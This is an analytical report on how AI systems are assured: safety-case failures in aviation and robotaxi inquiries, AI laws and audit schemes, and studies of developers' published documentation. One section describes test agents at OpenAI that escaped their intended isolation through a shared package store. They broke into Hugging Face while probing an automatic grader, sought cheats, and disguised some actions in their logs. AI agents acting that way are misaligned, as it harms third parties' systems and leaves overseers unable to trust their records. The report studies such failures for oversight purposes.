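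So the FAA had an assessment of a milder version of MCAS than the one on the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) explains that the software also did not get a detailed review, because Boeing had said early on that it would seldom activate. The inspector general's final report, quoted in The Columbian, adds that the FAA relies on manufacturers to say which changes are significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them. Boeing's safety assessment also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

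A closer look would have raised obvious questions about the software. It relied on a single sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could reset and then issue the same command again. The FAA (2021) listed both among the safety issues in its own review. Together, they meant that one faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down many times. DO-178C does little to catch wrong requirements of this sort.

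The FAA also delegated much of the work. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to carry out certification tasks on its behalf, which saves it from hiring thousands more engineers. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that Boeing's delegated staff had faced "undue pressures", and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN, 2019). The inspector general also concluded that the arrangement did not ensure these employees were independent enough.

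This does not show that delegation is always a mistake. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review panel took no position on delegation in general. It credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in an excellent safety record, about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. It also asked whether the delegation procedure had become so bureaucratic that it stifled communication between engineers. If so, extra forms could have made the problem worse.

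The panel was more critical of the rule for modified aircraft. Boeing could certify parts of the MAX under standards from 1967, when the FAA first approved the 737, and had to reassess only the parts that it changed or that its changes affected. Boeing followed this rule. The panel thought the rule worked for individual changes but did not deal properly with their combined effect, and warned that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". It recommended that regulators evaluate every change as part of the whole aircraft, including the crew, and that manufacturers design hazards out where they can instead of relying on pilots to react. The inspector general made 14 further recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

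The inquiries differ on how much of this was deliberate. The panel mostly describes poor communication, whereas a report by the majority staff of a US House of Representatives committee lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the main causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The difference matters for the remedy because a form asking how the software had changed since the last assessment might have helped engineers who had lost track, but would have done much less against managers who did not want the regulator to notice.

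### What Cruise told its regulators

Crash reports can help check a safety case because they record what happened on the road, but the company whose car crashed often writes them. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi also hit her. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

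Cruise had a video that showed all of this. In meetings with regulators over the following days, its staff played the video, or tried to, but did not mention the dragging aloud. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, connection problems prevented some officials from seeing that part. Telling the regulators about the dragging would have informed them better than the video did. Cruise also kept giving an incomplete account after it knew more.

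Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. The firm found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the causes the firm gave instead, including failed leadership, poorly coordinated internal processes and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The firm's 195-page report also recommended how Cruise could handle a crisis, comply with the rules and regain the regulators' trust.

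Smith (2024), who studies the law on self-driving cars, points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and GM. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. Its finding about intent therefore deserves less weight than if a court or public body had reached it. The report's findings could still be correct, and they did embarrass Cruise.

California withdrew Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It then admitted giving NHTSA a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums were small for a company of Cruise's size, and losing the permit was much more serious. At the end of 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

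The case also affects how much to trust crash statistics. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, though a later one included it. If nobody had seen the full video, a researcher would have found a record of a collision caused by another driver and missed what the robotaxi did next. Waymo's published comparisons avoid some of this problem because they count crashes regardless of fault, but outsiders still rely on the company to report how badly people were hurt.

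### The break-in at Hugging Face

No permanent body investigates AI accidents, so the closest equivalent to an official inquiry is an outside study of an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems. Hundreds of the agents worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine how the agents had behaved. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

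*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents completely from one another. Each agent ran in its own closed environment, but they all installed software from one shared store, which OpenAI's engineers had not set up to keep its users apart. About 1,200 agents used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

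A safety document stating that each agent ran in a separate environment would therefore have been accurate. In safety-case terms, the mistake was in the side-claim that nothing the environments shared could carry a message. A reviewer who checked only that the environments were separate would have approved the set-up, but asking for a list of everything they shared might have revealed the mistake.

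The test was also faulty. Some of the problems had no solution, which their writers did not know, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible problems. These were errors in the benchmark, like the broken coding tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, but they did more than distort a score. The break-in seems to have grown out of the agents' efforts to learn how the automatic grader worked.

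The agents also tampered with the records, which is more worrying for anyone who writes safety documents. They wrongly believed that the grader would read the logs of their work to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the logs. In about 7% of the logs that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. This risk did not arise with the Nimrod's fuel pipes, which could not alter the maintenance records. An assessor of AI agents has to keep the logs where the agents cannot reach them, or the system being assessed may have produced part of the evidence in its own safety case.

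This inquiry was narrower than the others. OpenAI set the dates it covered and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text. Because there were more than a thousand very long logs, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

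Legal powers would help, but they are not the only thing that makes an inquiry independent. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* points out that the Nimrod Review had no legal powers. Haddon-Cave, who led the review, worked on Ministry of Defence premises with some of the ministry's staff, but still named the individuals he blamed. He could also examine why the organisations had failed, which was outside the scope of the Hugging Face study.

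METR has since called for investigations that go further. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active during an incident, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker first report could give the public the basic facts.

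### The accidents that never happened

These inquiries are good evidence of how documents fail. Whether the Nimrod's bay had a fire suppression system was a checkable fact, and one such case is enough to show that a signed safety case does not guarantee that somebody has checked the hazards. The cases also suggest comparing the documents with the system as built. On the Nimrod and the 737 MAX, the documents described an earlier or imagined version of the system. In OpenAI's test, the engineers had not built the isolation they intended.

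Accident inquiries cannot show how often safety documents fail or how often they prevent an accident. Suppose an industry has 1,000 installations, 800 with a careless safety case and 200 with a careful one. Each installation with a careless case has a 1% chance of a disaster.

| | Disasters with a careless safety case | Disasters with a careful one | Share with a careless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care makes no difference | 8 | 2 | 80% |
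| Care halves the risk | 8 | 1 | 89% |

In both rows, inquiries would repeatedly find a careless safety case behind the disaster. With only nine or ten disasters to study, nobody could tell from the inquiries whether care had made any difference. The only sign of a benefit is that the second row has one fewer disaster, and no inquiry would show this because inquiries only examine disasters that happened.

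Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. Haddon-Cave knew that H73 was the hazard that mattered, but a reader in 2004 would have seen it among dozens of others. That is only a partial excuse, because a safety case with 40% of its hazards still open was unfinished by any standard. But safety cases often have faults even where there has been no accident. The Military Aviation Authority lists problems that HSE found in its ordinary reviews, such as assertions in place of arguments and major hazards that the writers never identified. If many safe installations have safety cases like that, finding the same faults after an accident is weaker evidence that they caused it.

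Like Buhl and colleagues, Sujan and colleagues (2016) note a lack of evidence that safety cases work. Despite their weaknesses, the recall studies of AI medical devices included devices that had not been recalled. For a similar study of safety cases, researchers would have to grade the documents for a whole industry before anyone knew which installations would fail. Since disasters are rare, they would probably have to count smaller events such as fuel leaks, which occurred about once a fortnight in the Nimrod fleet.

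## What AI laws and certification schemes require

To make an AI company prove that its system is acceptable, lawmakers can require it to document the system, test it, or let an outsider check it. The most extensive requirements in AI laws are for documentation. Few of these laws specify a test, and fewer still let an outsider test a system before people start using it.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

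The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or scoring borrowers, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. If the retailer's hiring tool were on sale in Europe, its maker would have to comply.

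Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin of the training data, the system's accuracy for particular groups, and signed and dated test reports.

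Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a hiring tool to test it before sale, using metrics and thresholds set in advance, so that the maker can't change the thresholds after seeing the results. But the maker chooses both the metrics and the thresholds. For example, it could require only that the tool select women at no less than four-fifths the rate of men across all posts together. A tool with a ratio of 0.85 would pass, even if it selected women for manager posts at half the rate of men.

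Somebody then has to decide whether the tool conforms to the Act, which provides two procedures.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Outside review (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The maker | A notified body, which is an organisation that a government has designated for this work |
| Quality management system | The maker checks its own | The notified body assesses it, and returns for periodic audits |
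| Technical documentation | The maker examines it | The notified body examines it |
| Tests | None beyond those already in the file | The notified body can ask for more, and runs its own if the maker's do not satisfy it |
| Access to the trained model | The maker already has it | Only when other ways of checking have proved insufficient |

Makers of tools for hiring, lending and education check their own compliance, a process called internal control. Makers of biometric systems need an outside review unless they have fully applied official European standards, and AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's own approval. For most uses on the list, nobody outside the company has to review the documentation or the tool before it is sold.

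The outside review is more demanding, but the notified body runs its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the maker's tests, which it learns about mainly from the file. If the file is convincing, the body may therefore run no tests of its own, even if the file is as wrong as the Nimrod's safety case.

Once a system is on the market, national authorities can demand its documentation and data, test it, and order the company to withdraw it. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

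None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet, so it is not yet known whether either route catches unsafe systems. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an EU regulation that came into force six days earlier, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amendment also simplifies the documentation that small and medium-sized companies must produce.

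### The EU code for general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted for the European Commission. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in another way.

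A signatory writes a safety framework and then a report on each model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by the day of release. It must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what would invalidate that reasoning, which is close to requiring a safety case. Every update to the framework or the report needs a changelog with the date, the version number, and what changed and why. Researchers have found developers altering commitments without telling anyone, and a changelog makes this harder.

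The Code sets much stricter requirements for tests than the rules for hiring tools do. Evaluators must try to get as much out of a model as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against a model that hides its abilities. The company in the invented cyber case would have broken this commitment with its first tests, which used plain questions and no tools. Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, unless they can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator without success.

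The Code makes weak tests easier to spot by requiring the report to include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. If 30% of the tasks in a test were broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro, five examples would have an 83% chance of including at least one broken task. If only 1% were broken, the chance would be about 5%.

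The AI Office sees far more than the public, which usually sees only a summary of these reports. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and it can also evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies. European law therefore gives the regulator more power to test a chatbot's underlying model than it gives anyone to test a hiring tool before sale.

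### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with every new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law does not name any test that a model must pass or require an outside audit.

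*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends this approach. Lawmakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

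This is a good reason to require documents before anyone knows the right tests. But the provisions for verifying what companies say are less developed than those that rely on their word. SB 53 lets California sue a company that lies or breaks its own framework, and it protects employees who report dangers, but it does not set up a body to test models. A company that stopped testing every three months would be breaking the law only if it had promised to test that often.

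New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident. The version legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. They later dropped the ban in an agreement with the governor, so the final law is mostly about disclosure.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking by requiring developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Transparency Coalition is a campaign group whose staff advised legislators on the bill. Two other California laws deal with auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling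 AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would replace much of this with federal rules. Members of both parties introduced the bill in July. It sorts companies into tiers by size, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
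|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed verifier assess its safeguards and report at least every six months |

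The auditor would check whether the company has followed its own framework, and the verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The distinction matters because a company can follow the established process and still produce something unsafe, as happened with the 737 MAX.

The auditor and the verifier would both get access to the company's records, staff and systems. The company could require the auditor to read documents on company premises and could restrict note-taking, but it could not make the fee depend on the result. The verifier would have to list any limits on its access in its report, and the government could order a further assessment to check the findings. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

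Under the bill, each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. Officials would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, but the bill does not prescribe any test. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, favours this approach because verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that the approach uses the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists. Competition could also weaken verification, since each company would choose its own verifier and might prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing their licences is meant to deter verifiers from being lenient.

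Verifiers must judge safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a looser standard than it sounds. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance per year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is one life a year, and a company could easily claim that faster medical research outweighs it. But that risk is 10,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example objective. Two competent verifiers could also agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model passes, because they valued the benefits differently.

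The size thresholds are another weakness. Officials could raise them but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. A dangerous model could fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and only a new act of Congress could bring it under the law.

The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This would replace California's disclosure rules with stricter ones for the largest companies and leave smaller frontier developers with fewer duties. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the plan for outside reviews. In August, one of the sponsors wanted to add rules on containing models because of the break-in at Hugging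 Face, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in committee.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has meanwhile relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a board committee to oversee all of this work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press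 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work.

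Companies must hire their auditors a month before they are required to have the standards those auditors will apply. This could work well if the auditors criticise the standards while they are still easy to change. But an auditor who helps write a standard is badly placed to judge it later.

### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not define who may do the outside assessment or what makes an assessor independent. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that assesses other companies' security and AI controls. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent review of the assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

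Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would gain if customers or governments came to expect accreditation. Her argument about the accord still seems right, because a company could choose a narrow scope, get a favourable report on it, and let customers take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

Desai thinks an assessment needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly auditor would need to have employed or contracted with experts in the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring them. The licensed verifiers would also have to prove their independence from the AI industry. That could exclude some of the people who know these models best, because many have worked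 for the developers or depend on them for access.

An independent firm with flawless procedures could still run a weak test and record the score correctly. Evaluations of whether a model is dangerous should therefore put technical skill first and use auditors' rules on conflicts of interest to keep the evaluators honest.

An accountants' institute and an AI insurance company have launched a joint certification. Desai describes it as an examination of a company's controls combined with technical tests of its AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. Both partners have a commercial interest, but an insurer also loses money if the tests miss an expensive fault, so its interests are closer to those of the people who rely on the result.

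*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them. This is sensible, provided that AI agents cannot alter the records. Some agents altered records in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Certifying organisations, people and systems

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. A certification body checks that these arrangements exist and that people follow them, and usually checks again every year.

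The invented company could earn this certificate with its plain test. It would have to show that it had and followed a procedure for testing models, recorded the score and considered it at a meeting. The certifier might ask how the company chose its tests, but would not have to give the model tools and retest it. A buyer who sees the certificate should still ask for the model's test results.

The bodies that certify companies against the standard are also new to this work. When the UK government published its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the national accreditation service was still running a pilot to approve them.

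The roadmap compares several ways to raise the quality of assurance, and the government has chosen to start with the people who do it. It plans a professional code of ethics and a description of the skills an assessor needs, followed by a certification or registration scheme, perhaps for auditors first. The government considered it premature to certify assessors' methods or accredit their firms, because standards for testing AI are still changing and a certificate could wrongly suggest that experts agree on a method. Certification can also be slow. One well-known cybersecurity scheme took an average of six months to a year, and several generations of an AI model can appear in that time. The roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products.

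This order is cautious and mostly convincing, but certifying people leaves the central problem unsolved. A qualified assessor can still choose a poor test or accept too little access, just as qualified accountants at Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books. The roadmap acknowledges the access problem and proposes that the new professional group work out what information assessors need. It also cites a finding that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm, which suggests the methods need at least as much attention as the people.

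The government also has an economic aim. It estimates that assurance already adds about £1 billion a year to the British economy and could add more than £18.8 billion by 2035. It was right to consult assurance firms on the roadmap, because they know the practical obstacles best. But these firms would benefit from rules that made customers buy more assurance, so their support for more assurance is weak evidence that it works.

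### Whether to require documents or tests

The strongest reason to require documents is that courts can enforce them. A judge would struggle to decide whether a model is safe enough, but can check whether a company did what its framework promised. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that ignored its own framework would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Cruise's false report to its regulator led to a criminal fine even though nobody had settled how safe a robotaxi must be.

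Documentation requirements also stay useful for longer than requirements to run specific tests. If a law passed in 2024 had required developers to use SWE-bench Verified, they would now have to run a test that OpenAI has abandoned as unreliable. A requirement to explain and justify the choice of tests would not have become outdated.

Written claims can also help injured people. New European rules on product liability, which cover software, apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court will presume that its product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. Good records therefore help a company defend itself, and it gains less by leaving a known fault unrecorded. The FRONTIER Act would expose verifiers to little liability of this kind. They could lose their licences, but injured people could sue them only for deliberate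 misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Auditors of company accounts face a much greater risk of being sued.

The main objection to these laws is that a company can comply without finding out whether its system is safe. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both forbid false statements, but a company can run a weak test and describe it accurately without breaking that rule. Likewise, an employer can comply with New York City's hiring-tool law whatever the impact ratio in its bias audit.

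Holding companies to their own promises can discourage them from making good promises. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to test each model for a month, with tools and outside attackers, and another promises only "appropriate testing". If the first stops after three weeks, it has breached its framework, and an auditor must report the breach. The second could stop after three days and pass. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less.

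Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting a minimum standard for everyone. The FRONTIER Act would let officials do this, and the EU's Code already does it by requiring testers to match a realistic attacker. Lawmakers can also give someone the power to run a test that the company did not choose. These remedies work best together, because a minimum standard is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can repeat the test, and an outside tester needs an agreed level at which a model fails. US federal law currently has neither, and the audits due to begin under the White House Accord will measure each company against standards it wrote itself.

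## Studies of the documents AI developers publish

Laws that rely on documents work only if companies publish the documents and put something useful in them. Researchers have mostly checked this by content analysis, in which they write a list of questions, read many documents, and count how often the documents contain an answer. This method is good for finding what companies leave out but much worse for checking whether what they include is true, because the researchers usually see only the document.

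### Model cards on Hugging Face

The first large study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), looked at model cards four years after Mitchell and her colleagues proposed them. It examined 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 43% of the models had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that indicate each section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

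| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly wrote down what they already knew. Someone who has just trained a model can quickly copy out the settings, but the limitations and evaluation sections take more work. Model cards with an evaluation section didn't always report results. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found performance results in only 27% of the sections, or about 4% of all cards. The true share may be higher, since a method that sorts sentences could easily miss a table of scores.

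The text of 542 of the 639 environmental sections matches the template of a tool that builds models automatically, so software appears to have written them. Automation makes a section easy to fill in, and the carbon figures may well be accurate, but a count of filled-in sections doesn't show how many developers thought about environmental impact or even saw the section.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is rare in this field. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote fuller cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. Each card was about 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. In one batch of 16 models, average downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%). In the other batch, of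 26 models, they rose by 2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, so the holiday fell within three weeks of both. With samples this small, the 29% could be partly due to chance. Downloads are also an odd measure of success for a safety document, because a card that clearly explains a model's faults should deter some users.

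### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Most of those 32,111 cards came from individuals and small teams. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by university researchers, covers the large companies. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from the size of the training data to whistleblower protection. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

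The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The results for testing are the most relevant to assurance.

| What the company tested | Companies that published adequate results | Companies that published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 |
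| The model's risks | 4 of 13 | 1 |
| Whether its safeguards work | 3 of 13 | 0 |

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. This uncertainty was one of the two problems that led OpenAI to stop using SWE-bench Verified. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies have commercial reasons for the pattern in the first column, because capability scores help sell a model and reports of risk could be used in a lawsuit.

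The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but changes to the Index make the apparent rise and later fall in transparency less clear. Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025, and 55 were new. The researchers also made some indicators stricter, so that a company could no longer earn a point by saying that its model generates text. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote their own reports for the Index, but in 2025 only seven of 13 did, and the researchers compiled the rest from public sources. The 2024 rise is also doubtful because companies had not written reports for the first edition.

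However, some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies scored in both years, and some companies withdrew facts they had previously disclosed. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. IBM and Writer scored higher under the same harder indicators, so the new indicators could be met.

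A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the form. Reports that companies wrote scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled. The gap was smaller, 4.6 points against 3.5, on six indicators that depend on facts anyone can look up, such as whether the company has released the model's weights. Some low scorers are probably more secretive, and some just didn't fill in the form.

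Even published information can be hard to find. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators per company and missed information that they had found on eight. The final scores include both sets of findings, but most readers of these documents don't have a team of experts or weeks to spend.

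### Scoring the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published in line with promises made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score for each criterion ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than firm wording such as "we will".

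The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, which makes it hard to say later that a company has accepted too much. Almost none described a way to look for kinds of risk they had not listed. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

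Comparing a young industry with nuclear power may be unfair, and Stelling and colleagues accept that their standard is aspirational. They also compare AI developers with one another, which avoids this problem. If a company copied the best-scoring provision on each criterion from its competitors, its framework would score 54%, three times the median. Those provisions come from different companies and might not all fit together, but at least one AI developer had been willing to publish each of them.

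The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They graded only whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold that was far too high. A company may also do more or less than its framework promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, the company in the United Arab Emirates that finished third.

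A developer's ranking depends heavily on which documents the graders read. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a broader range of safety practices, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%.

Scores also go out of date. The 34% belongs to version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### How companies describe their revisions

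It is hard to hold a company to commitments that it can quietly change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of each revision companies disclose. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of the same twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the companies had published of their changes. Seven companies had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

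A change counts as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asks whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There are three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's changelog states that the response to a "high" risk rating went from not releasing a model to deploying it with mitigations.
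- **Partly announced.** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence", but not that reviews would become less frequent.
- **Silent.** Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and its account of the revision never mentioned this.

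The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has a strict form, which treats a partly announced change as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Zhu found 42 material changes between the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, and the second, from April 2025. OpenAI's account announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The rate of unannounced changes is 57% if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 24% if they are not (the lenient rate). One of the ten changes left out concerned outside testing. OpenAI had said it would continue to give researchers and governments access to its models, but the new version left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion.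 None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first to second | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
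| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
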